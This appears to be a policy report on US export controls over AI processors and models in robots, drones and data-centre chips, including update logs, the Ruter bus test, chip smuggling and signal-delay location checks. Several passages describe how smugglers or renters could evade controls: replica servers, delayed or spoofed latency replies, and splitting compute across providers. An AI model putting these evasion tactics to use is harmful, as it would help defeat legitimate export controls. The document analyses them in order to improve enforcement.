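| Access for inspectors | Declared sites and, under the Additional Protocol, other places | Declared plants; any site after a challenge | Company records; visits abroad that depend on foreign cooperation |
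| Physical traces of an omission | Particles on surfaces | Residues in samples | An extra chip or file, if someone opens the machine |

Some of the missing information about chips would be fairly easy to supply. A robot maker that starts the year with 1,000 modules, buys 9,000 and ships 8,500 inside robots should have 1,500 left. If an auditor counts 1,200, 300 have gone somewhere else. This accounting would be more exact than it is for uranium, because auditors can count modules without measurement error. BIS would need the module maker's sales figures and a count of the modules in the finished robots, and nobody currently has to provide either.

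The second report also has a precedent, since the United States already gets import data from Canada. It could ask other friendly governments for the same data. This would help with missing shipments more than with missing parts, because a foreign import record for a warehouse robot probably contains no more information about its processor than the American export record does.

Bookkeeping cannot work for models, even in principle, because a company that copies its weights to a thousand unauthorised drones still has the original, so its stock does not fall. Producing weights also leaves fewer traces than enriching uranium, which requires a plant and leaves particles behind. Training a large model requires many chips, but copying a finished one requires only a memory card.

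Inspections would also be harder to defend politically. Governments give nuclear and chemical inspectors wide powers because they regard a hidden bomb programme or nerve-gas stock as dangerous enough to justify them. It would be hard to persuade anyone to accept unannounced visits to every maker of robot vacuum cleaners. Regular audits might be acceptable for a few makers of military drones or very powerful robots, and so few companies would be much easier to inspect.

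### How quickly the agency acts

Even a true and complete declaration is of little use if BIS reads it after the robots have reached the wrong buyer. BIS keeps an internal watch list, and a company on it gets closer scrutiny if it appears in a later licence application. Staff are supposed to add a company to the list within days of closing a check with an unverified result. The inspector general examined the 94 such checks related to Russia and Belarus.

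| When staff added the party to the watch list | Checks |
|---|---|
| On time | 26 |
| After 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| After 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| After more than a year | 23 |
| Never | 15 |

The longest delay was 706 days, and some additions came only after the auditors had asked about them. BIS blamed the delays on its heavy workload when sanctions on Russia were expanding fastest. Legal cases generally take four to five years, and BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus that it opened in the period under review.

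Pressorg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* reports that nearly 80 of the more than 300 intermediaries in Yle's data, about a quarter, later came under US or EU sanctions. Since most of the 300 made only one delivery, many of those sanctioned had probably already finished their business with Russia.

BIS sometimes stops goods in time. In fiscal year 2025 it recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures. It can do this because the government receives an export record before the ship leaves, which is an advantage over learning about a shipment from a company's files. But an official has only days or hours to become suspicious, and has to do so from whatever the record contains. For a robot, that is a general description and a buyer's name that may be new. A processor field would be more useful here than almost anywhere else, because software could compare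 it with the destination before departure.

### Processors from the wreckage

Much of what governments know about processors in military drones comes from drones that crashed or that Ukrainian forces shot down. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence works with Ukrainian research institutes to take them apart (ArmyInform, *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile*, 2026) and lists their parts in an online database. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the database had 6,377 component records and 214 weapon entries in November 2026. Nine of the component records list Nvidia as the manufacturer, for parts from several drones and a cruise missile.

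The nine records may represent more than nine modules, since one record can stand for a type of part that examiners have found many times. They also can't be used to estimate what share of Russian drones carry Nvidia hardware, because examiners see only the weapons that reach them in reasonable condition. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* had already identified a Jetson module in the Lancet-3, where it helps the drone find and follow targets.

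Private researchers do similar work. RUSI, a British defence institute, inspected Russian Orlan drones and compared the parts with manufacturers' product descriptions and serial numbers. It thought most of the parts were probably genuine but warned that the trade in counterfeit chips makes it hard to be certain. Spleeters (2024) told a US Senate committee that Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, had dismantled over 220 weapons from Russia, Iran and North Korea during two years of work in Ukraine and recorded more than 10,000 semiconductors.

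To trace a part, the researchers photograph its markings and ask the manufacturer who bought it. The manufacturer can usually find the distributors that received parts with those markings, as the group explained in The Record's *Ukraine's drone whisperers*. The researchers then compare answers from different manufacturers to find customers that appear more than once, and examine those customers' trade records. By early 2024 they had sent more than 1,000 requests and received over 350 responses.

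Tracing a part can be slow. In September 2024, a Texas Instruments executive told senators that the company had been talking to Conflict Armament Research since February and was still working through questions of customer confidentiality (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The executive added that parts change hands many times. The manufacturer's records normally end with the first few sales, and each later owner has to be willing to say who the next owner was.

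Date markings are more immediately useful. At the same hearing, an executive of the chipmaker AMD said that its parts found in Russian weapons were typically five to 15 years old (Defense One, 2024). Exporters have to keep records for only five years, so they could lawfully have discarded the paperwork for many of those parts before anyone asked for it. This seriously weakens the argument that an agency can always demand the records later.

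The Jetson Orin in Russia's S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile is much newer. Ukrainian intelligence announced the find in August 2026, and The Insider reports that the markings give a production date of March 2025. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* dates the processor's packaging to October 2025. Both dates can't be right for the same module, because a factory has to package the processor before building the module. On either date, the part went from the factory to a Russian missile and then to a Ukrainian laboratory in at most 17 months.

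Both dates also fall well after the invasion, which rules out an old Russian stockpile. When its parts turned up in Russian drones, the chipmaker u-blox listed four possible routes: purchases before the sanctions, resale of surplus stock through brokers, smuggling, and removal from civilian products (Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components*). A date code can rule out the first but cannot distinguish between the others. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that modules in other Russian drones were Jetson Orins, but said it had not sold them to Russia and could not track each device after resale.

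A module can also reach Russia inside another company's product. The Jetson Orin in Russia's V2U attack drone was part of a computer from the Chinese company Leetop, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. If an American distributor sold modules to a Chinese computer maker without knowing of any military use, it may have filled in every document correctly, and the later sale to Russia would not have created a new American export record.

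Wreckage can also reveal something about software. Some of the drones with Jetson modules held unencrypted data, in which examiners found images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack. No American declaration requires this information, and a dishonest drone maker would be unlikely to volunteer it. The examiners were partly lucky, since encryption would have made the files much harder to read.

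They still could not tell from the module who had supplied it. Declarations would be most useful at this point, because if export records included the module's serial number, an investigator could look it up. But if someone had taken the module out of a delivery robot, even a perfect record of its sale would lead only to the company that built the robot.

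## What changes after the machine is sold

A declaration describes a machine on one date, but a warehouse robot may work for years after that. Even if the Ohio company had filed a fully accurate declaration for its ten robots, naming the processor, the AI model, the developers of both and the buyer, four ordinary events would make parts of it out of date.

| Event | What is inside | Who made it | Where it is | What it runs now |
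|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update replaces the model | Still correct for the hardware | Wrong if another developer made the new model | Still correct | Unknown |
| The robot starts using a model on a server | Still correct | Developer of the remote model unknown | Correct for the robot, unknown for the server | Unknown |
| Someone replaces the processor module | Unknown | Unknown | Still correct for the robot, but not for the old module | Correct only if the new module runs the old model |
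| The owner sells the robot abroad | Correct until the new owner changes something | Same | Unknown | Same |

Updates are the most frequent of these events. If the company releases a new navigation model every month, a robot that works for eight years will run nearly a hundred models, and the declaration describes only one. Revelli, in *Every connected robot is a dual-use device*, argues that a robot's military potential lies in what someone can reprogram it to do without changing a component. Revelli runs a company that sells lawn robots and advertises its Western supply chain, so he has an interest in the argument. He is right that software can change a robot's purpose, but its hardware still limits what it can do. A robot with a weak processor cannot run a large model, and one without an arm cannot pick anything up.

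Switching a robot to a remote model is even easier than updating its installed model, because someone only has to enter a server address in the robot's settings. The weights on board can stay unchanged, so their hash would still match the declaration if an inspector computed it, even though a different model, perhaps in another country, was controlling the robot. The server's operator can also replace that model later without sending the robot an update.

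Replacing a processor module with an identical one changes only the serial number, but that can mislead an investigator who later looks up the number. An upgrade matters more because it can change what the machine is able to do. Replacing a computer built around Nvidia's AGX Orin with one built around Thor nearly quadruples the machine's total processing performance. The owner can then sell the old module to anyone, including a drone maker.

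### How the car and robot rules treat change

A software update alone does not require a new declaration under the connected-car rule. A carmaker could therefore replace its driving network twelve times in a year and then confirm the old declaration for the next model year, provided the new networks had no Chinese or Russian link. This makes sense because BIS's rule is about origin, which does not change when, for example, a French supplier improves its own network. But officials would learn nothing from the confirmation about what the cars can do.

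The carmaker must still correct a misleading error about the source of the software within 60 days of discovering it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this duty ends ten years after the original filing. Because the deadline depends on discovery, a company that never rechecks an old supplier may never find an error it has to correct. If the carmaker finds that a product no longer qualifies, it has 30 days to stop any prohibited conduct and apply for an authorization.

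The ban covers the import and sale of new cars. It probably doesn't cover a Chinese AI model that a carmaker sends to a car it sold last year, but the carmaker would have a much weaker defence if it had planned the switch to that model before the sale. Companies may also import radio hardware without declaring it if it is for repairing cars from before model year 2030.

By contrast, FCC rules have since December 2025 barred changes to authorised equipment that is on the Covered List. Foreign-made robots were added to the list on 28 July 2026, and Sidley explains that without special relief, those already authorised could not have received even a security patch. Foreign drones had been under the same bar for 30 days the previous winter, between their listing and the first waiver.

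The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued on the day the robots were listed, allows them to receive software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include all updates that keep a device working, such as security patches and changes for compatibility with a new operating system. A navigation model that stops a robot from hitting shelves presumably qualifies, but a model that lets a household robot recognise faces is harder to fit under that wording, and the notice contains no test for such cases.

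Whether a maker must tell the FCC about an update depends mainly on how the update affects the radio. A Class I change, which does not worsen the characteristics that the FCC accepted when it authorised the device, generally needs no filing. For a Class II change, the maker must submit full information and test results and wait for the FCC's acknowledgement before selling the modified product. A new AI model would normally leave the radio signal unchanged, so the maker could install it without telling the FCC. The FCC therefore has a procedure for checking updates in advance, but uses it to control radio interference rather than to assess what a robot can recognise or do.

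The waiver also keeps makers' update channels open. The agencies behind the listing feared that hostile actors could take control of foreign robots remotely (FCC, 2026), and an update channel is an obvious way to do it. But closing the channels would have left known security holes unpatched in robots that Americans already own, so the FCC's choice seems right for most household robots. The FCC had already extended the drone waiver by two years in May 2026, so an extension for robots would not be surprising.

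The waiver does not cover hardware changes, and *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the law-firm alert on the listing, concludes that a maker needs a separate waiver for them. The certification company Nemko reads the rules more strictly, at least for parts that process data. It says that changing such a part makes an old robot a new model, which then needs a conditional approval from the Department of War. Under that reading, a maker whose processor goes out of production would have to hand over a bill of materials to keep selling the robot with a substitute. US officials could then learn more about a new processor in a foreign robot than about a new AI model in the same robot. But this information would come only from makers that sell in the United States, not from an owner in Singapore who opens up a robot and changes its hardware.

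### Selling the robot on

Suppose the Singapore distributor sells two of the Ohio robots to a warehouse in Vietnam, and the warehouse later sells one of them to a dealer in Russia. Both sales are re-exports under US law. Each time, the seller has to check the item, destination, buyer and use again under the rules in force that day, even if the robot is second-hand. The sale to Vietnam needs no licence if the buyer and use are ordinary, but the sale to Russia needs one because US rules cover practically all machinery going there, however weak its processor. Even a sale to another company in Singapore can need a licence if the new user or use is restricted, since US law also covers transfers within a foreign country.

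The AI model is sold along with the robot. If the Ohio company has not published the model's weights, they also remain subject to US law, and the seller would have to consider them separately. A Vietnamese warehouse manager selling old equipment is unlikely to know this.

Nobody has to file a US record of either sale, and the export regulations contain no general duty to report one's own violation. BIS encourages voluntary disclosure by reducing penalties for companies that report themselves. In 2024 it also changed its penalty guidelines so that deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation can count against a company. An American manufacturer is more likely to respond to that threat than the Vietnamese warehouse is.

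Anyone who has made a statement to BIS, for instance in a licence application, has a narrower duty to notify the bureau in writing if an important fact changes. An exporter whose licence named a particular warehouse as the end user would probably have to notify BIS on learning that the robot had moved. The Ohio company never applied for a licence, and its export record truthfully described the distributor as a reseller, so the later sales made none of its statements false. The duty is therefore weakest for machines that needed no licence, which is most of them.

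The maker may be the first to notice an unlawful sale, for example when a robot sold to Singapore connects from a Russian network address to get its monthly update. Once the company knows of the sale, it is not allowed to service the robot, so it will stop the updates, but it can do that without telling BIS. A company that fears awkward questions about its distributor may prefer not to report the sale, and BIS would then depend on a tip from an employee or a competitor.

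### What Ruter found in a Chinese bus

A Norwegian test of electric buses is a well-documented example of what technical testing can add to a maker's assurances. Ruter organises public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, which it says is about half of the national total, a figure Fortune (2025) repeats. In the summer of 2025 it put two electric buses in an isolated space inside a mountain, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. The testers wanted to know whether the cameras could send images out and whether the supplier could affect the bus remotely.

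Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that, of the Dutch and Yutong buses tested, only the Yutong could receive software updates over the air. The buses' cameras were not connected to the internet. The Yutong bus received updates through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, which also gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

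Yutong rejected the conclusion. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. The two accounts differ partly because Ruter examined what the connection could reach, while Yutong described how it uses the connection. Even if Yutong always asks for approval, the path to the power supply remains. Ruter did not report that anyone had ever shut down a bus this way.

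Movia, the transport authority for the Copenhagen region, relied on a review by the consultancy EY, which used questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that Yutong scored 100 percent for documented compliance in the software-update category, and that Movia saw no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk. This is consistent with the Norwegian result, since a bus can have both excellent update procedures and a connection to its power supply. But an export-control agency that works only from declarations would have seen the same perfect score as Movia. Singapore has asked for both kinds of evidence. Manufacturers assured its transport ministry that existing electric buses could not receive remote commands, and the ministry also arranged independent technical assessments.

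Ruter's result is limited evidence about AI. The test covered one Yutong bus, and Ruter compares the functions of current buses to those of a 2016 car, so nobody was looking for a neural network that drives. Ruter expects the risk to grow as buses get driver-assistance systems and autonomy. *BYD Shark 6* (2026), a later Australian experiment by Fortify Labs, does not fill this gap. It demonstrated how someone with a maker's remote access to a Chinese pickup could abuse that access, but it assumed the access from the start and is not evidence that BYD has abused it.

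The remedy is also less certain than Ruter first suggested. Ruter found that the bus was easy to isolate because only one connection linked its critical functions to the outside world. It began work on a firewall and on a way to delay updates so that it can examine them before they reach the bus. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, object that Ruter's test did not show that removing the SIM card would be enough, as is popularly believed, and that a vehicle may also communicate through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite signals or a hidden electronic SIM. They add that makers encrypt their updates and treat the contents as intellectual property. An operator that delays an update may therefore learn when it arrived and how large it was, but not what it does.

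### Keeping the information current

The most direct remedy would be to make companies renew their declarations after every major update. BIS estimates that a submission under the car rule takes 75 to 150 hours. At that rate, a robot maker that released a major update every month would spend 900 to 1,800 hours a year on filings for one product, though repeat filings should be quicker. BIS would also have trouble keeping up, because 36 such makers would send it as many filings as it expects from the whole car industry.

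Much therefore depends on how "major" is defined. A new processor, a new developer, a different parent model and a move to a remote server are all fairly easy to define, but a change of purpose is not, because it may take only a little further training, which a rule based on update size would miss. Regular reporting has a precedent, since makers of foreign robots that receive a conditional approval must file quarterly reports. According to Sidley, officials will compare these reports with the maker's plans for American production, which include hiring, factory space and investment.

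The privacy objection to renewed declarations is mostly about trade secrets, because a filing about a product line contains little about the machines' owners. A series of declarations could reveal which functions a company is developing. Confidential treatment, which companies can already request under the car rule, is a reasonable answer to most of this concern. The objection that the filings would cover only the maker's own updates is harder to answer. If the distributor in Singapore fine-tunes the model, the Ohio company may have nothing to declare.

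Update logs held by the maker would cost far less. Each entry would record the robot's serial number, the date and the hash of the new model. At 200 bytes an entry, monthly updates to 100,000 robots would fill about 240 megabytes a year. The maker should also keep the weights so that an investigator can test them. Eight years of monthly versions at 4.4 gigabytes each come to about 420 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Most of the cost would come from answering requests and protecting the archive from theft, since it would hold every version of the company's model.

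The car rule's ten-year record-keeping duty offers a legal model for keeping update logs, and BIS can subpoena the records. But the rule lists records such as contracts, invoices and import papers, so a regulator would have to add update logs explicitly. Large buyers could also ask for the logs in their contracts. Movia plans to seek clearer terms on remote access, updates and security incident reporting, but someone buying a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't have that bargaining power.

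Owners have more reason to object to logs than to declarations. A record of connections can reveal when somebody is at home, and a network address gives a rough location. The maker could address much of this objection by recording only the country, deleting the address, and releasing entries only in response to formal requests for named serial numbers. The log would still be the maker's own account, but an operator that delays updates, as Ruter plans to, could keep a second record for comparison, and remote attestation could confirm which model a robot loaded at startup. Neither would help with a robot whose owner has disconnected it and installed an open model.

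Registering owners would help track resale, which an update log records only if the robot stays in contact with its maker. Drivers already register cars, and many countries require registration for all but the smallest drones, so the administrative cost per machine need not be high. But the United States has limited jurisdiction abroad and cannot easily make a warehouse in Vietnam register a robot. It could require American makers to make registration a condition of sale, and the makers could refuse updates to any machine whose new owner had not registered. That would give honest buyers a reason to comply. A smuggler would give a false name or do without updates, whereas the location checks proposed for data-centre chips would not rely on information from the owner.

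Registration also raises the most serious privacy problem, because a central register would amount to a government list of homes containing machines with cameras and microphones. The risk would be smaller if the maker kept the register and officials could search it only by serial number, but a maker can lose data or come under pressure from its own government. The privacy objection seems decisive for household robots, since export-control agencies have little use for the information. It is much weaker for heavy drones and powerful commercial robots, because their owners are usually companies and BIS would want to know about an unexplained resale.

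## How this compares with controls on data-centre AI chips

The US government watches data-centre AI chips much more closely than it watches robots. A shipment of these chips can be worth millions of dollars, often needs a licence and usually goes to a building that an inspector could visit. The chips are therefore a good test of how much an agency can learn when the goods are valuable and the rules are strict.

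### What BIS learns from a licence application

The ten Ohio robots went to Singapore without a licence application. By contrast, a company that wants to send H200s to a Malaysian cloud provider must first tell BIS what it is selling, how many units, to whom and for what use, and wait for an answer. BIS can refuse the sale or approve it with conditions.

A licence application describes a plan, and BIS learns much less about what happens to the chips afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a buyer has on site. If a cloud provider received 1,000 chips in March and 500 in June, then resold 700 in July, the records would still show 1,500. BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres that it has approved as "validated end users",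 but its general record-keeping rules don't cover inventories.

### The conditions for selling H200s to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demands its most detailed information about AI chips from companies that want to sell them to China. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit covers memory, which TPP does not measure. BIS names two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit, while the MI325X only just qualifies. AMD advertises about 2,615 trillion eight-bit operations per second for the MI325X, and multiplying 2,615 by eight gives a TPP of roughly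 20,920.

The applicant must state the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, interconnect speed and peak power draw, and explain any change to its specifications since launch. It must also report how many units it has shipped to customers in the United States, because the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received in the same product. A company that had delivered 400,000 H200s to American customers could therefore send at most 200,000 to China and Macau.

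An independent laboratory then picks and tests a sample from every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in any party to the sale. It confirms that the chips perform at or below the declared level, and the exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping. The tests must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

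No comparable check exists for a robot's processor. A laboratory would probably catch a reseller who shipped a powerful module with the data sheet for a weak one. But it finishes testing before the chips leave the country, so its certificate doesn't show where they are a month later.

BIS relies on what the buyer tells the seller for information about the buyer. The applicant passes on a description of how the buyer checks its customers and of its physical security, along with a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. BIS promises to check relevant parts "routinely", using whatever methods it considers appropriate. It expected the new policy to produce about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one closely.

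One condition even covers AI models. If the Chinese buyer rents out its chips, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on them to an end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. If a robot maker in Shenzhen rented licensed H200s, trained a walking model and installed it in 10,000 robots, the condition, taken literally, would require the applicant to disclose every customer who buys a robot. BIS can hardly have intended that. The condition would also be very hard to enforce, because a file of weights does not show which chips trained it.

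### What foundries and packagers report

The presumption that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip gives foundries and packaging companies a reason to find out what they are making. Avellar and Grunewald note that the same rule requires foundries to send BIS quarterly reports with customer information about certain chip designers. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also lists reporting duties among the rule's additions. BIS can therefore learn about a designer before any customer has bought the finished chip.

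This information also covers some chips for machines, because a foundry applies the rule before anyone has put the chip into a server or a robot. BIS probably learns more about onboard compute from the foundry rule than from any other data-centre control. But the reports identify who designed the chips, not which machines they go into, so BIS might learn that a Chinese firm had ordered 50,000 robot processors without learning whether they went into lawnmowers or drones.

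### Remote users and five more countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, attributes this to BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014, which put cloud computing outside export rules. Officials could have confirmed by inspection that chips were still in South-East Asian data centres, but they had no general right to know who was using them.

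The November rule changes this for large customers by requiring a licence for data centres that supply them with more than 12 million TPP. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in Johor that takes on such customers a year after its chips arrive may need a licence even if its owner had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or they risk restrictions on future exports.

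BIS excludes commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. To apply that exclusion, a data centre's operator has to know what its customer is running, and would probably have to ask the customer. A company could also rent 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected providers, for a total of 33 million. If the limit applies separately to each provider's facilities, none of the providers would need a licence.

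Exporters of advanced chips to Singapore and the four other countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion now either apply for a licence or, if the buyer is a US company or its subsidiary, send BIS a report. BIS therefore learns about an American cloud company's chips in Singapore without having to approve the sale. Ten robots with Thor modules could go to Singapore without an application or a report.

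### What the controls missed

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the problem arose after computer makers had built the chips into servers for data centres and cloud providers. He had previously said he was certain that nobody was diverting his company's chips to China, according to *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (CBS News, 2026).

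Huang's company has some of the best sales data in the industry, so his admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, though not of its scale. He also described a problem familiar to robot-chip makers. Nvidia sells many chips to server builders and distributors, which may sell them to resellers. The resellers sell to data centres, which rent computing power to others. Asked about those renters, Huang said that "they're not my customers". Like the Ohio company, a chip maker is generally not liable for a resale it did not know about, but Avellar and Grunewald note that it is not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out.

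Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that the Commerce Department was investigating it. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the products. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was still building a large data centre in Malaysia in October 2026. Huang told senators that Nvidia was investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent press reports. Nvidia had good reason to research such a large customer, but it still did not have a full list of the companies connected to it.

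Senators from both parties want to know whether the government had warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company. The answer also matters for judging the controls, because a warning would mean that officials had noticed something and the weakness lay in what happened next, whereas without one they may have missed the problem altogether. Senators also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which bears on Nvidia's judgement as a seller but is not evidence of where any chip went.

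Avellar and Grunewald also describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with copied labels and serial-number stickers. During an inspection, one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. If this is true, an officer who only counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong.

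| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China | Huang, in testimony | Admitted, without a figure |
| Chinese developers use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand remotely | Committee chairman Tim Scott, citing reports | Reported; older BIS opinions treated cloud computing as outside export rules |
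| Megaspeed or its affiliates helped divert chips to China | Lawmakers and press reports | Allegation; Nvidia is still investigating |
| Nvidia knew about diversion | Some of its critics | Allegation; Huang denies it, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia |
| Three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips | Federal prosecutors | Criminal charge |

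The legal position on past remote use is also disputed. In the November rule, BIS made assertions about older arrangements, and Morrison Foerster considers those assertions contestable.

The evidence that AI chips are smuggled is much stronger than the evidence of how many. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. No official records count smuggled chips, so the estimate relies on indirect evidence, such as reported deals, and on the researchers' judgement about how much goes unreported.

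If the median is right and the chips were as powerful as H200s, they would be enough for about 185 clusters of the size that now triggers the remote-access control. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and does not cover 2025 or 2026. Even so, it shows that official records leave the number of chips very uncertain. Officials had licence applications, export filings and a handful of large suppliers to question, but outside researchers could not narrow the figure to within a factor of ten.

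### Locating a chip by signal delay

Most of the proposed remedies try to establish where a chip is after the sale. The cheapest uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation. The time until the signed answer arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

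Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip is supposed to be in Kota Tinggi, the Malaysian district where Megaspeed has been building, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply within 2 milliseconds of sending a query, the chip is at most 2 × 200 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometres from the landmark. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 300 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

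A slow answer is much harder to interpret. If it arrives after 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or in Kota Tinggi behind a congested connection. An owner can also delay the answer to hide the chip's location. Every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature also adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

The opposite trick, making a distant chip look close, works only if the landmark's operator allows too long a response time. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal takes at least about 20 milliseconds to make the round trip. If an operator in Singapore accepted anything under 25 milliseconds because local connections were slow, a chip on Hainan with a fast private line could pass. This is why Avellar and Grunewald want many landmarks close to places with a high risk of diversion. They also want a register of where each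 chip should be, because without one nobody would know that a silent smuggled chip should have answered.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the yearly cost would be at most $12.50 per chip. Researchers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. But the method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect a theft from a warehouse. An attacker who took over a landmark could also falsify the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, but that rating is their own judgement, not the result of a trial.

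Random return requests are cruder and need no network. BIS would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to, for example, a US embassy. If an owner had resold 100 of its 1,000 chips and BIS asked for 20 at random, the chance that at least one was missing would be 88 percent. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45 percent a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips), so removing a few more should not cause much disruption. BIS would first need the register, and embassy staff would have to recognise chips with forged serial numbers.

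An auditor can also inspect by live video, telling staff which rack to open, but must guard against computer-generated images, for instance by asking someone to hold up a code. On-site inspection is harder to fool but costs more. After the alleged Super Micro deception, inspectors are advised to check that machines actually run and to have a chip prove its identity with its secret key.

### Checking users and uses

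A chip can be at its approved location while serving a customer who should not have access to it. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters collect the buyer's ownership structure, directors, facility addresses and intended use, then check them against corporate records in commercial databases. BIS could compare the exporters' reports with licences and shipping records, and software could flag any large buyer without a report. These checks might have exposed unknown affiliates earlier, but only if the databases listed them.

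An auditor checking how customers use the chips can start by asking whether the declared use fits the customer's business. For example, a small biology laboratory renting an enormous cluster would warrant further questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up a company whose business fits the order.

Cloud providers have better evidence in their billing records. They could calculate how much computing each customer has used:

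operations = peak operations per second × share of peak actually used × seconds × number of chips

A group of 758 H200s reaches the 12 million TPP limit. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 percent of peak the group would perform about 7.8 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. At that rate, it would need nearly eleven years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the withdrawn entry for model weights. But training the robot-arm model OpenVLA, including its underlying language model, took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, which the same chips could perform in less than five days.

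A Chinese robot maker could therefore rent slightly less than the limit, train a new robot model every week and download the weights. BIS aimed the limit at the largest models, and it may well be sensible for that purpose, but it is far too high to reveal who is training models for machines.

### Legislation and Nvidia's tracking software

The Chip Security Act would make the commerce secretary require location verification for exported advanced chips. It calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" and does not prescribe signal delay as the method. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as pending in their September paper.

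Nvidia has developed location verification for its chips without being legally required to. Huang told senators that it had developed and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling by verifying the identity and location of chips, including those beyond its immediate customers. Nvidia had earlier confirmed that it was working on a method of verifying location based on signal delay.

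Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the software. This seriously limits its usefulness, because smugglers have the most reason to refuse it. Voluntary tracking could still help if most honest data centres adopted it, because a large customer's refusal would then be a warning sign. But BIS would benefit only if Nvidia passed the warning on.

### The objections from industry

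Some companies object to tracking because they fear it would make chips less secure. Nvidia argued in 2025 that a hidden back door or remote off-switch would give hackers a way into its chips. That is a good argument against an off-switch but a weaker one against a signal-delay check, which only needs the chip to respond to a signed request. Customers would still have to let their chips contact a server run by an American company, and a foreign government might refuse to allow this in its own data centres.

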